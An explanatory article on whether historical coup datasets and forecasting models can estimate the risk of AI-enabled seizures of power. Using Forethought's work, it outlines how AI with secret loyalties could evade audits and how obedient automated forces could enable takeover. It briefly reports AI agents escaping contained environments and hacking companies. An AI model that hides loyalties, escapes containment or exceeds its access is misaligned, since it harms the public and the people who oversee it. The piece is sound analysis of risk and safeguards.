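# Can Historical Coup Data Forecast AI-Enabled Seizures of Power?

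## What do coup data record, and how are forecasts made from them?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually military officers, to remove the sitting government. Several hundred have occurred since 1950, and about half succeeded. Social scientists have used statistics to look for the causes of coups since the 1970s, and in the 2010s a few began publishing regular forecasts of the probability of a coup attempt in each country.

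Coup forecasts are based on past coups, nearly all of which needed the help of many people, such as soldiers to hold the capital and officials to keep the ministries running. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would seize state power by using advanced AI to do work that used to need many cooperating people. No such coup is on record. How much the data on past coups can help in estimating the likelihood of one depends on what those data contain.

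### What counts as a coup

Many researchers have adopted the definition in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which counts as a coup attempt any illegal and overt move by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the chief executive. The move has to be illegal, so Powell and Thyne left out a Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. It also has to be overt, which excludes an alleged plot in Haiti in 2000 that ended with the arrest of eight police officers before anybody had moved. The plotters may be civilians who hold a position in the state, and an attempt counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 therefore failed, because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

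Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists of coups into 2,141 candidate events, then checked these against news archives. They ended with 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Many of the events they excluded had happened but did not fit their definition of a coup. They excluded 153 cases in which rebels fought the government from outside, 167 with no open attempt to take power (mostly plots and rumours), 18 carried out by foreign governments or mercenaries, and 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers. A self-coup can end a democracy as thoroughly as a military coup can, but it falls outside the definition because the executive stays in place.

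Researchers who care more about the fate of democracy than the fate of the leader often study democratic breakdown instead of coups. Breakdown means that a country falls below a dataset's threshold for democracy, whether through a coup, a self-coup or gradual erosion. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019), for example, predicts "adverse regime transitions" rather than coups. The same country can have a high forecast risk of breakdown and a low forecast risk of a coup, or the reverse, without either forecast being wrong.

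The largest list of coups is the *Coup d'État Project*, maintained by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. It runs from 1945 to early 2026 and holds 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies thwarted before the plotters acted. It includes self-coups, labelled auto-coups, and doesn't require plotters to hold any position in the government. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a third dataset, Colpus, which also covers the period since the Second World War. It records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their relationship to the ruling regime, so that users can distinguish a coup that replaces a whole regime from one that replaces only the leader.

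Whether an event counts as a coup depends heavily on the definition. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol and interrupted the certification of his election defeat. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classifies the event as both an attempted dissident coup, because organized groups from outside the government had planned to take control of the certification, and an attempted auto-coup, because of evidence that Trump was actively involved in displacing the authority of Congress. Besaw and Frank (2021), who also study coups, called it election violence. An essay in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, explained that the event falls outside narrower definitions because the people with weapons were civilians, whereas a coup uses the forces of the state. Neither type of coup identified by the Cline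 Center would count under Powell and Thyne's rules.

In early 2021 the Cline list held two other events in the United States, according to the broadcaster KION: a 1948 conspiracy by members of the Communist Party, and the 1996 murder of an Arkansas family by white supremacists who hoped to found a separate nation. That gives a forecaster three American events to learn from, none of which looks much like a general taking over a capital, whereas Powell and Thyne's list has no American events.

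The lists are also revised over time, so any rate computed from them depends on the version used as well as the definition of a coup. The Cline total rose from 975 to 1,161 between December 2022 and February 2026. According to the Cline Center's version history, 113 of the 186 additions came from other scholars' work, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions for the following weeks.

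### The base rate

A base rate is how often an event has occurred per unit observed. For coups, the usual unit is the country-year, one country observed for one year. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017*, the technical write-up of a forecast, counts 414 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data since 1960 against roughly 9,500 country-years, or 4.4 attempts per hundred country-years. The share of country-years with any attempt is under 4%, since a country can have several in one year.

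Coup attempts became much rarer over the period this average covers. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, report five to ten attempts a year in the older data and two to four a year since 2001. At the second rate, there were 32 to 64 attempts over the sixteen years to 2016. With a little over 190 states, those years contain about 3,100 country-years, so the recent rate is 1% to 2% per country-year. Subtracting those attempts and country-years from the totals leaves some 350 to 380 attempts over about 6,400 country-years for 1960 to 2000, a rate of 5.5% to 6%. The rate for the Cold War alone was probably somewhat higher, because this earlier period includes nine years after it ended. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* shows with the same data that attempts have grown rarer particularly since then.

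The rate of coup attempts hasn't fallen steadily. The Hindu counted 22 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data from 2010 to 2019, about 1.1 per hundred country-years, and 14 from 2020 to July 2023, about 2 per hundred. A forecaster's starting estimate for an average country varies by a factor of five, depending on which decades they consider comparable.

A hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given period, given that it has not happened yet. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) estimates monthly hazards. Its data cover up to 168 countries and include 45 cases between March 2001 and March 2014 in which a leader lost office against the country's own rules, by coup or otherwise. Spread evenly across countries and months, these cases give a hazard of about 0.17% a month, or 2% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a decade would be 18%.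 The paper's models instead use a "split-population" design, which allows for the possibility that some countries are not at risk at all and estimates the hazard for the rest. This is a sensible way to treat a country with no events, but the data alone aren't enough to tell whether such a country is immune or has been lucky.

### From past years to a probability

A base rate gives every country the same forecast. To tell countries apart, forecasters start with a table in which each row is a country-year. The columns hold predictors measured before that year, and a last column records whether a coup attempt took place. Beger and Michael Ward, a political scientist at Duke University, included in their 2017 table the leader's years in office, whether the leader took power irregularly, facts about the regime, and measures of the economy and society, including growth, population, infant mortality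 and the spread of mobile phones and the internet. They also included world food and oil prices and the number of coup attempts in the previous ten years.

The next step is to fit a model, which means finding the rule that best connects the predictors to the last column. Logistic regression is the traditional choice. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values into a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability with the formula

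p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country with no coup attempt in the last ten years scores −4, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. If an attempt in that period adds 1.5 to the score, an otherwise identical country that had one scores −2.5, and its probability is 7.6%. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the coups that occurred, and the many years without one, as likely as possible.

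Beger and Ward used two more automatic methods. Lasso regression penalizes large weights, so predictors that contribute little get a weight of zero. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which splits a random portion of the rows by yes-or-no questions (was there a recent attempt? is growth below some level?). Beger and Ward used both methods to forecast successful coups and failed attempts separately, averaged the two methods' forecasts for each outcome, and combined the results into the chance of any attempt. For Turkey, the models gave a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one, or about 10% for any attempt. Entering a country's latest row into the models gives its forecast for next year.

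Researchers have not settled which predictors to include. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, found about a hundred proposed causes in the literature and no agreed baseline model. They tested 66 of them in more than three million regressions on monthly data from 164 countries, changing the accompanying variables each time. Most effects did not survive these changes, but slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence held up best. The economists caution that a variable that fails this test may still matter.

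In one simple account of why people stage coups, plotters weigh what they would gain from success against what they would suffer if they failed. Their chance of success depends heavily on whether they can coordinate in secret and reassure each other that enough people will join. Forecasting tables don't record these factors directly, so forecasters use economic growth and past coups as proxies. Statisticians call a model built this way reduced-form, because it fits past correlations without representing the decisions that produce them.

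### Ranking well and being right about the level

Forecasters judge such models separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a forecast ranks riskier cases above safer ones, and calibration is whether events given a probability of, say, 5% happen about 5% of the time.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is calculated by pairing each country that had a coup attempt with each country that had none, then finding the share of pairs in which the country with the attempt had the higher forecast. For example, suppose five imaginary countries have forecasts of 12%, 10%, 6%, 2% and 1%, and coup attempts follow in the first and third. This makes six pairs. The 12% country has the higher forecast in all three of its pairs, and the 6% country has the higher forecast in two of its three. The AUC is therefore five out of six, or 0.83. Random guessing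 scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Checking calibration takes more cases. The five forecasts sum to 31%, so if they are calibrated, about 31 attempts should occur over a hundred such years. If only ten occurred, the probabilities would be about three times too high. The AUC would not reveal this, because dividing every forecast by three leaves the ranking unchanged. A model can therefore be good at ranking countries by risk, such as Burundi above Belgium, but poor at predicting how many coups there will be. Calibration matters more than ranking for estimating how likely an event is in one particular country.

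Beger and Ward trained their models on data from 1960 to 2006 and tested them on 2007 to 2016. For coup attempts of any kind, the AUC in the test years was 0.81. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure that reflects how many of the alarms were real, was only 0.05 out of 1. That score is better than it looks, because the baseline for this measure is the share of cases with an event. For coups, that share is one or two percent in recent years, according to Predictive Heuristics' notes to a later forecast. Still, most of the countries a model flags will not have a coup attempt that year.

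### The forecast for 2017

Ward and Beger published coup probabilities for 161 countries for 2017. Burundi had the highest, at 12%, followed by Turkey, where an attempt had failed the previous summer, at 10%. Syria had 9% and Russia 6%. Even in Burundi, a year without a coup was far more likely than a year with one. The forecasts added up to about five attempts that year, three of them successful.

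The United States came out at about 2%, in 103rd place. That is a low position but much higher than almost every other rich democracy, because some of the models use infant mortality, which is higher in the US than in its peers. Infant mortality doesn't directly cause coups. It tracks poverty and weak government across the world, but it probably means something else in the US. Beger also pointed out that the models contained no variable for Trump. The worries of the time were about a break with American traditions, which a model built from structural averages can do little to predict.

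Ward and Beger were fairly confident about the ranking (discrimination), but warned that their total was probably too high (calibration), since the training data came largely from years in which attempts were far more common. If the true rate was the recent two to four attempts a year, and the excess was spread evenly over all countries, the American figure would fall from 2% to about 1%. Even 1% is high compared with the record of rich democracies.

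Fewer coups succeeded than forecast. Only one leader fell to a coup in 2017, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe in November, and The Conversation reported in December 2018 that nobody had overthrown a head of state since. One successful coup against an expected three is in line with the warning, but it is weak evidence, because if three were the right expectation, chance alone would produce a year with one or none about one time in five. A single year can't settle much about calibration when coups are this rare.

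Other groups have forecast coups over shorter periods. CoupCast, a project of the foundation One Earth Future, made monthly forecasts using its own dataset of leaders and elections. Political Violence at a Glance's *Elections and Coup Risk in Zimbabwe One Year after the Coup d'État* explains that CoupCast built the dataset because one that includes only elections that were held would miss the link when plotters strike to prevent an election, as in Mali in 2012.

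### Who and what the data leave out

Some omissions are due to gaps in the records. Beger and Ward's table leaves out about 30% of country-years for lack of data, many of them from newly independent former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where military coups were especially likely. Other omissions follow from the definitions, so more archival research would not fix them.

If the heads of a technology firm used its systems to take control of a government, with no soldier or minister among the plotters, Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude the event, as they exclude attempts by mercenaries and rebels. If a president used the same systems to make himself impossible to remove, that would be a self-coup, which the rules also exclude. The Cline Center would probably record both, since its dissident coups can involve business owners and its auto-coups involve sitting leaders. But its dissident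 category also includes the Arkansas murder, so it is a poor guide to how often business owners with real power have attempted coups. The requirement that an attempt be overt could also exclude a quiet takeover of a state's computer systems, which might produce no visible sign, such as troops in the street, for a long time.

The other gap concerns the force behind a coup. The Cline Center's first criterion for a coup is that some person or persons initiated it, and Powell and Thyne's definition covers who plotted, against whom and how openly. Their definition doesn't distinguish between coups carried out by people and by machines, because until now people have always carried them out. Their data would count a colonel's seizure of the capital with autonomous drones as the same kind of event as a seizure with three battalions. Data on human forces are also poor. Beger and Ward had to leave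 out the size and budget of the military and the number of rival security forces because the figures were too patchy, so their predictors never included the manpower available to plotters or to a government resisting them.

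## What would AI change about seizing power?

Coup plotters have nearly always depended on other people, who could refuse to help, so forecasters never needed a variable for this dependence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end it. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to very capable AI.

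The argument starts from the fact that armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Even a dictator needs enough of these people to keep doing their jobs, and their reluctance to carry out illegal orders has long been a check on power. If machines could do this work as well as people, and obeyed one person, that person would not need anyone else's consent. Strikes would lose their force too. Discussing the report with Daniel Filan in August 2025 (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP), Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power eventually returned it to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. A regime that could replace the unhappy people with AI might not have had to give up power.

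Forethought's argument concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. They would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 the three authors wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years, though there was broad disagreement. The authors don't assume that anyone has learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. An AI that only appeared obedient could still carry out a coup for a human plotter, who might then lose power to it.

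### Machines that obey one leader

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI that does the work of soldiers or officials and takes its orders from one person or a small group. Singular loyalty mainly empowers heads of state and senior officers, who already have a say in whom the state's machines should obey. They needn't be planning a coup when they use it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict.

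Governments could easily make the mistake of building military robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. A commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want obedient weapons, and they would seem consistent with current practice, in which military AI follows instructions and human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. A better rule is hard to write because a court and a president may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. Davidson thinks a robot army under a president's sole control would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would make it illegal.

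Military automation would overturn the assumption in coup data about how many people must agree to a seizure of power. A US president who wanted soldiers to help him seize power illegally would probably fail today, because American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. With automation, the number of people needed could fall a long way without reaching zero, and the whole army would not have to be automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside, and Davidson suggested to Filan that a loyal 10% of an automated force might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

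### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI with a "secret loyalty" appears to serve the army or ministry that uses it while advancing somebody else's interests. Forethought thinks that executives at a leading AI company are most likely to benefit, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also secure such loyalty. The main worry is that if AI comes to do most of a company's research, systems with a secret loyalty could build it into their successors, and an army might eventually buy one of those.

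Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, however, Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to insert it into a prominent system unnoticed. Davidson also pointed out that a plotter might hesitate because someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model.

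Coup data contain only plots that somebody noticed, including the thwarted conspiracies on the Cline Center's list. Recruiting accomplices is dangerous because any of them may talk. A company head whose AI did the work would need few accomplices or none, so the plot would be less likely to be noticed and recorded.

The definition that most forecasters use also assumes that plotters come from inside the state. Filan asked whether arms manufacturers had ever used their own fighter planes to stage a coup, and Davidson knew of no case. He explained that weapons need soldiers to operate them, and that the military trains those soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law. He added that several companies supply an army, so they would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need to collude with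 others. Davidson's nearest precedent was a US fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country, but it still relied on that country's army.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add a country's foreign enemies to the list of possible plotters, because they might take over the AI that controls its armed forces. Powell and Thyne's rules would also exclude such a takeover.

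### Capabilities that only a few people have

"Exclusive access" means a handful of people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. It empowers company executives, as well as officials who can demand access on national security grounds. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink. Training costs are rising quickly, and the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, according to an estimate in Forethought's report. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away from its rivals, and governments might merge projects for security. Once AI could replace the researchers, fewer people inside each project would have access.

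In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about how companies use their own AI systems. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They expect companies to use their most advanced AI internally first and never release some systems. If those systems rapidly improved AI itself, a company could accumulate power without outsiders detecting it, which could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

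Exclusive access matters for coup data mainly because it affects how long preparation takes. Building a private army today is slow and visible, and a government would shut it down long before it became a threat. Forethought argues that AI able to do both the research and the factory work could cut the time needed to months, with no human workers to blow the whistle. This would also increase the number of possible plotters, because they wouldn't need an existing army to have adopted autonomous weapons first.

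The dangers reinforce each other. A company head with an obedient AI workforce could order it to plant hidden loyalties in later systems, and auditors with weaker AI might be unable to find them. A head of state with the best AI advisers could ask them how to get loyal systems adopted.

### A higher risk or a new kind of event

The weaker of Forethought's two claims is that AI raises the risk of familiar coups and of elected leaders gradually eroding democracy, even without robot soldiers. AI could cause job losses and bitter political divisions, which have been associated with coups and erosion in the past. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might care less about its citizens' prosperity, as happens in some countries rich in oil or minerals. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use legal powers that had gone unused for lack of staff, for example to prosecute opponents selectively,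 and would replace officials who might have leaked information or refused orders.

If only the weaker claim is true, a general would still need officers and an elected leader would still need allies, so past cases remain a sensible comparison. Forecasters would have to judge how much AI had raised the old rates. Much of the increase might show up in data on democratic breakdown rather than in lists of coups. Davidson, starting from the historical record, thinks that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but less so against leaders who dismantle checks from within. He cites Hungary and Venezuela.

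The stronger claim is that AI creates a new kind of event, in which one person seizes a state without any human supporters. Forecasters have no historical rate to adjust for this. Far more would also have to go wrong for it to happen. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI, and three require an army that has already widely deployed fully autonomous systems. The fourth, quickly and secretly building a new force, relies on technology even further from what exists. Davidson guesses that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up".

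Some cases would fall between the two claims. If an elected president replaced most of the civil service with obedient AI and then dissolved the legislature, that would be a familiar type of self-coup, but it would require far fewer accomplices.

### Would it work?

Davidson conceded to Filan that robot soldiers who replace humans one for one are a simplification, and that he expects hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company with a secretly loyal model would have to extend its control to all of these systems without being caught by the contractors' reviewers or by a military already on guard against Chinese interference. Davidson said this might not be doable. Forethought's partial answer is that if one company's AI designs most of the systems, they may share the same weaknesses however varied they look. The objection mostly counts against a takeover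 by a company, because a head of state who openly insists that every system obey him has no secret loyalty to hide.

Filan raised another deterrent for companies. Executives who had given their AI a hidden loyalty would know that AI can hide its aims, and might fear that it was hiding some from them. Davidson agreed that this fear would make a worried company hesitate, but he expects companies to deploy their AI widely because they won't be that worried.

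Drones and other machines also need fuel, electricity and spare parts, and for now humans run the ports, power stations and factories that provide these. Forethought replies that robots could eventually do this work too. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after production scales up, but accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match humans at every task. Until then, dockers and grid engineers could refuse to work, just as soldiers can refuse orders. However, they would probably have to hold out for weeks, and a coup can be over in days.

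In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that AI systems in government offices will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future. If so, a ruler would still depend on others, but on a smaller and different group. The officials under threat may also resist. China's Zero Trust system searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption and flagged 8,700 officials, but local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. This is only one case, and the system monitored officials rather than replacing them, but it comes from an autocracy whose rulers had strong reasons to keep the system. Still, a ruler who needs only a small technical staff is in a very different position from one who needs an army.

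Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI that turns against its makers, so his doubts apply only partly to people who use AI to seize power. A rogue AI would start with no lawful authority over any weapon, while a president already commands the armed forces.

Rivals with equally good AI can use it to resist the plotters. Forethought accepts that wide access to AI would make it hard for a small group to take over a country, and Davidson thinks that even two separate developers would help a lot. Each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, or one company's AI could control a robot while the other's could shut it down. Rival AI would help less against a leader whose machines were openly loyal. Opponents could ask their own AI for advice, but they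 couldn't install it in government-controlled robots, and it would have no legal authority to act.

AI might make coups harder. Soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders out of fear, confusion or ambition, and a machine trained to refuse them could be more dependable. Forethought recommends such training, along with a rule that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Whether armies will adopt these limits is doubtful. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, compares the problem with nuclear weapons, where a few people also control overwhelming force. Nuclear states developed safeguards to ensure that only genuine orders take effect and that one compromised part cannot make the whole system fail. Commanders have good reason to want the same for AI, because these safeguards protect their control. They often resist rules that require a second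 person's approval or let subordinates refuse orders, because such rules limit their own power, and the rules typically need their consent. Armies may therefore end up better protected against hackers and disloyal suppliers than against their own leaders.

Filan doubted that perfectly law-abiding machines would be desirable. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and in many crises it is unclear what the law requires. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. Power struggles settle such crises today, but a government that automated its army would decide in advance, perhaps unknowingly, which side the army would take.

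### How far the premises hold in late 2026

Armed forces still depend on people. Torges wrote in October 2026 that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, because officers and soldiers stand between the command and the use of force and can exercise independent judgement in narrow circumstances. He thinks advanced AI could lead to their removal, so the central premise of the stronger claim is still a prediction.

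Some governments plan to go further. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. Neither statement shows that a machine has taken over work in which an official might have refused an order. Both come from autocracies, whereas much of Forethought's concern is about established democracies.

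Recent incidents suggest that AI companies don't yet have the control over their systems that a plotter would want. Steckler mentions agents that escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them, hacked companies and probed government websites. OpenAI's agents were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are evidence that AI agents can hack, and the argument that AI could help someone seize power depends on this ability. But anyone using such agents in a coup would have to worry about what else they might do.

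Few companies lead AI development. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, and Forethought took this as a sign that the field was already concentrated. But the lead had passed between the three companies and none held it securely, which counts against exclusive access. Rankings like this mostly compare released models. Exclusive access depends more on how far ahead a company's unreleased models are, and in 2025 no rule required companies to disclose that.

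## Why might a model fitted to past coups fail once AI is in use?

Models fitted to past coups are based on armed forces that depended on people, as armed forces still do. If AI changes that, the models may mislead, however well they forecast coups before. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas described a similar problem, explaining why models that forecast the economy well could be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy.

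### Lucas's critique

When Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, governments used large statistical models to compare policies. Most of these models included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, because years with higher inflation had tended to have higher output and lower unemployment. A government might conclude that it could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas showed why this conclusion could be wrong.

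In his example, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot immediately tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. It guesses that demand explains part of the rise, and produces more. Output therefore increases only when prices rise faster than firms expected:

output = normal output + c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation stays close to 2% for twenty years and firms come to expect it. A statistician who compares output with inflation over those years finds that output is higher by a stable amount, c, for each extra percentage point of inflation. Expected inflation never varies, so its effect becomes part of the model's constant term. If the government then raises inflation to 7% and keeps it there, the model predicts a lasting gain in output of 5c. Once firms expect 7%, the gain disappears. The slope was accurate for the twenty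 years, but firms now interpret a price rise differently.

Lucas argued that the equations in these models summarize people's decisions, which depend on the rules people expect to face, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". For example, standard estimates of an investment tax credit's effect assumed that firms thought the credit was permanent. If firms knew that such credits came and went, they would hurry to invest while one lasted. Lucas calculated that a credit available for one year and then withdrawn for five, on average, would have about 4.5 times the effect in the standard estimate, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this somewhat.

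Lucas wrote that his conclusion mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, because forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors. His critique is a fairly small problem for a forecast of next year's coups while armies consist of soldiers, but a much larger one for a forecast covering a decade in which armies might automate.

### From firms to plotters

A coup attempt also results from many people's decisions, such as a colonel's decision to join a plot and his soldiers' decisions to obey him. If slow growth raises a model's predicted risk of a coup, the weight on growth summarizes how these people have tended to behave when growth was slow. They made their decisions when a coup needed many people's cooperation. That has been true in almost every row of the forecaster's table, so, like the expected 2% inflation, it has no column of its own.

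AI could change the weights in two ways. First, people who still had a choice might choose differently. For example, officers who learned that machines would replace them in three years might attempt a coup while they still had troops, so the risk could rise before the machines arrived. Lucas made the same argument about firms. Second, some people might lose their influence over the outcome. A soldier's readiness to refuse an illegal order prevents nothing if the order goes to a drone instead, even if the soldier's views and expectations are unchanged.

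Lucas's argument doesn't fully cover the soldier's case. In a footnote, he separated the effects of new technology on production from the changes in behaviour that concerned him, and suggested that a random walk probably describes the technological effects well. A random walk moves up or down unpredictably, whereas Forethought expects AI to push in one direction, towards coups that need fewer people. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues more broadly that unstable relations, which need not come from people's expectations, are a problem for any statistical model of economic behaviour. This broader critique is enough to support a forecaster's worry about AI and coups.

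### A model with one predictor

The problem is easiest to see in a very simple model. Suppose the only predictor is officers' discontent, measured from 0 to 1, and the model calculates a score with invented numbers:

s = −5 + 2 × discontent

Under the logistic formula, a country with contented officers has a 0.7% chance of a coup attempt each year, and one with thoroughly discontented officers has a 4.7% chance. Assume these figures are exactly right for the past.

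Now suppose the country with contented officers replaces most of its army with machines that obey whoever controls their software. The few remaining officers are still contented, so the model's estimate is still 0.7%, whether several institutions share control of the software or one person has it all.

The forecaster might try to fix this by adding a second predictor for how concentrated control of AI is, also from 0 to 1:

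s = −5 + 2 × discontent + b × concentration

But concentration was 0 in every past country-year, so b is always multiplied by zero, and every value of b fits the historical record equally well. If b is 4, a country with contented officers and fully concentrated control has a 27% chance of a coup attempt each year. If b is 0, the chance stays at 0.7%. If b is −2, perhaps because the machines reliably refuse illegal orders, the chance falls to 0.1%.

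Economists would say that the data do not identify b. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) explains that, by the standard definition, the data identify a number in a model only if that number has the same value in every version of the model that would produce the same data. Computer output can hide this problem. Some programs drop a column that never varies. Lasso regression, one of the methods Ward and Beger used, would set the column's weight to zero, which a careless reader might take as evidence that concentrated control doesn't matter.

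### Three kinds of failure

AI could push familiar predictors to values that have never occurred. A model that includes army size, for instance, might have to forecast coup risk for a major power with five thousand soldiers. Logistic regression would extend its curve to the new value, and a random forest would treat the country much like those with the smallest armies in its data, but neither forecast would be based on evidence about such a country.

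Medical researchers have studied this problem because they often develop a test on one group of patients and use it on another. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) describe a common remedy of giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new group. This can work if the predictors relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups and the data include some similar cases. If a dataset on heart failure contains only men, no reweighting can make it represent women. Similarly, a coup forecaster could give more weight to small, well-equipped armies but not to automated ones, because there haven't been any. Data from the first countries to automate would help if the predictors still related to coups in the same way.

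Reweighting can also make predictions worse, even when similar cases exist. Dockès et al. trained models on 90,000 participants in a British health study to predict who smoked, then tested them on people of different ages. Reweighting improved a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse, because it can make a model rely heavily on a few cases, which leaves the model more easily misled by chance. The risk is greater with coups because there are only a few hundred attempts to learn from.

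A predictor's meaning can also change while its values stay within their usual range. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which covers 150 countries over four decades, found that the military's influence in government was by far the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. Low military influence has usually meant that civilians controlled the officers, but in a country with an automated army it might mean that few officers were left to object. If machines replaced influential generals, the model's risk estimate would probably fall, while Forethought's argument implies that the risk would rise.

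*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting prediction models, calls this change "concept shift" and says it is generally hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way. More old data would only give a more precise estimate of the old relation, and reweighting the data would not help because every past case reflects that relation. The forecaster needs cases from after the change, or some other reason to expect a particular new relation.

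Finally, the model may fail because it predicts the wrong outcome. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, a takeover by the head of an AI company would not count as a coup. Refitting the model on flawless data every year could improve its forecasts of coups by officers, but it would still give no estimate for such a takeover. Forecasters could widen the definition to include one, but the data would still contain no AI-enabled coups for the model to learn from.

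AI might make coups more common without changing which kinds of countries have them. This milder change is close to Forethought's weaker claim, that AI raises the risk of familiar kinds of coup. *Shift Happens* describes a correction for it based on Bayes' theorem, which is easy to apply but requires the new average rate of coups, and the old data cannot supply that rate. The forecaster converts each probability into odds, then multiplies by the ratio of the new average odds to the old. If the average risk rose from 2% to 4%, a country with a 10% risk under the old model would have a risk of about 18%.

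### How soon would a test detect the change?

Statisticians call a change in the relation between predictors and outcome a structural break, because a model fitted before it misleads afterwards. The best-known test for one is the Chow test. It fits one model to the whole period, then separate models to the years before and after the suspected break. If the relation has changed, two models should fit much better than one. The test measures the improvement with the formula

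F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here S is the sum of squared errors of the single model, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the models before and after the break, k is the number of coefficients in each model, and n is the number of observations. A large F suggests a break. For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as coups, statisticians usually compare likelihoods instead of squared errors, but the logic is the same. S₂ cannot be calculated without observations from after the break, so the test cannot be used to predict one.

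Coups are so rare that if AI changed how often they happen, forecasters could take years to detect it. Suppose there are three coup attempts in an average year, in line with the recent record, and AI doubles the rate to six. Even at the old rate, about one year in twelve would have six or more attempts by chance. A forecaster who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, would need about three years of data.

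That calculation assumes the rate doubles everywhere. If it doubled only in the tenth of countries that automated first, and those countries started with average risk, detecting the change would take about thirty years. A single AI-enabled coup would be much more informative, but the forecast is needed before one happens.

### Does the critique matter in practice?

Most economists accept Lucas's logic, but evidence that it matters has been hard to find. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, gathered all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique and many studies that refuted it for particular economic relations. They also tested one relation themselves, British demand for money, and it held up. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, describe how Keynesian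 economists of the 1970s and 1980s had already used such investigations to argue that the critique was irrelevant to practical modelling.

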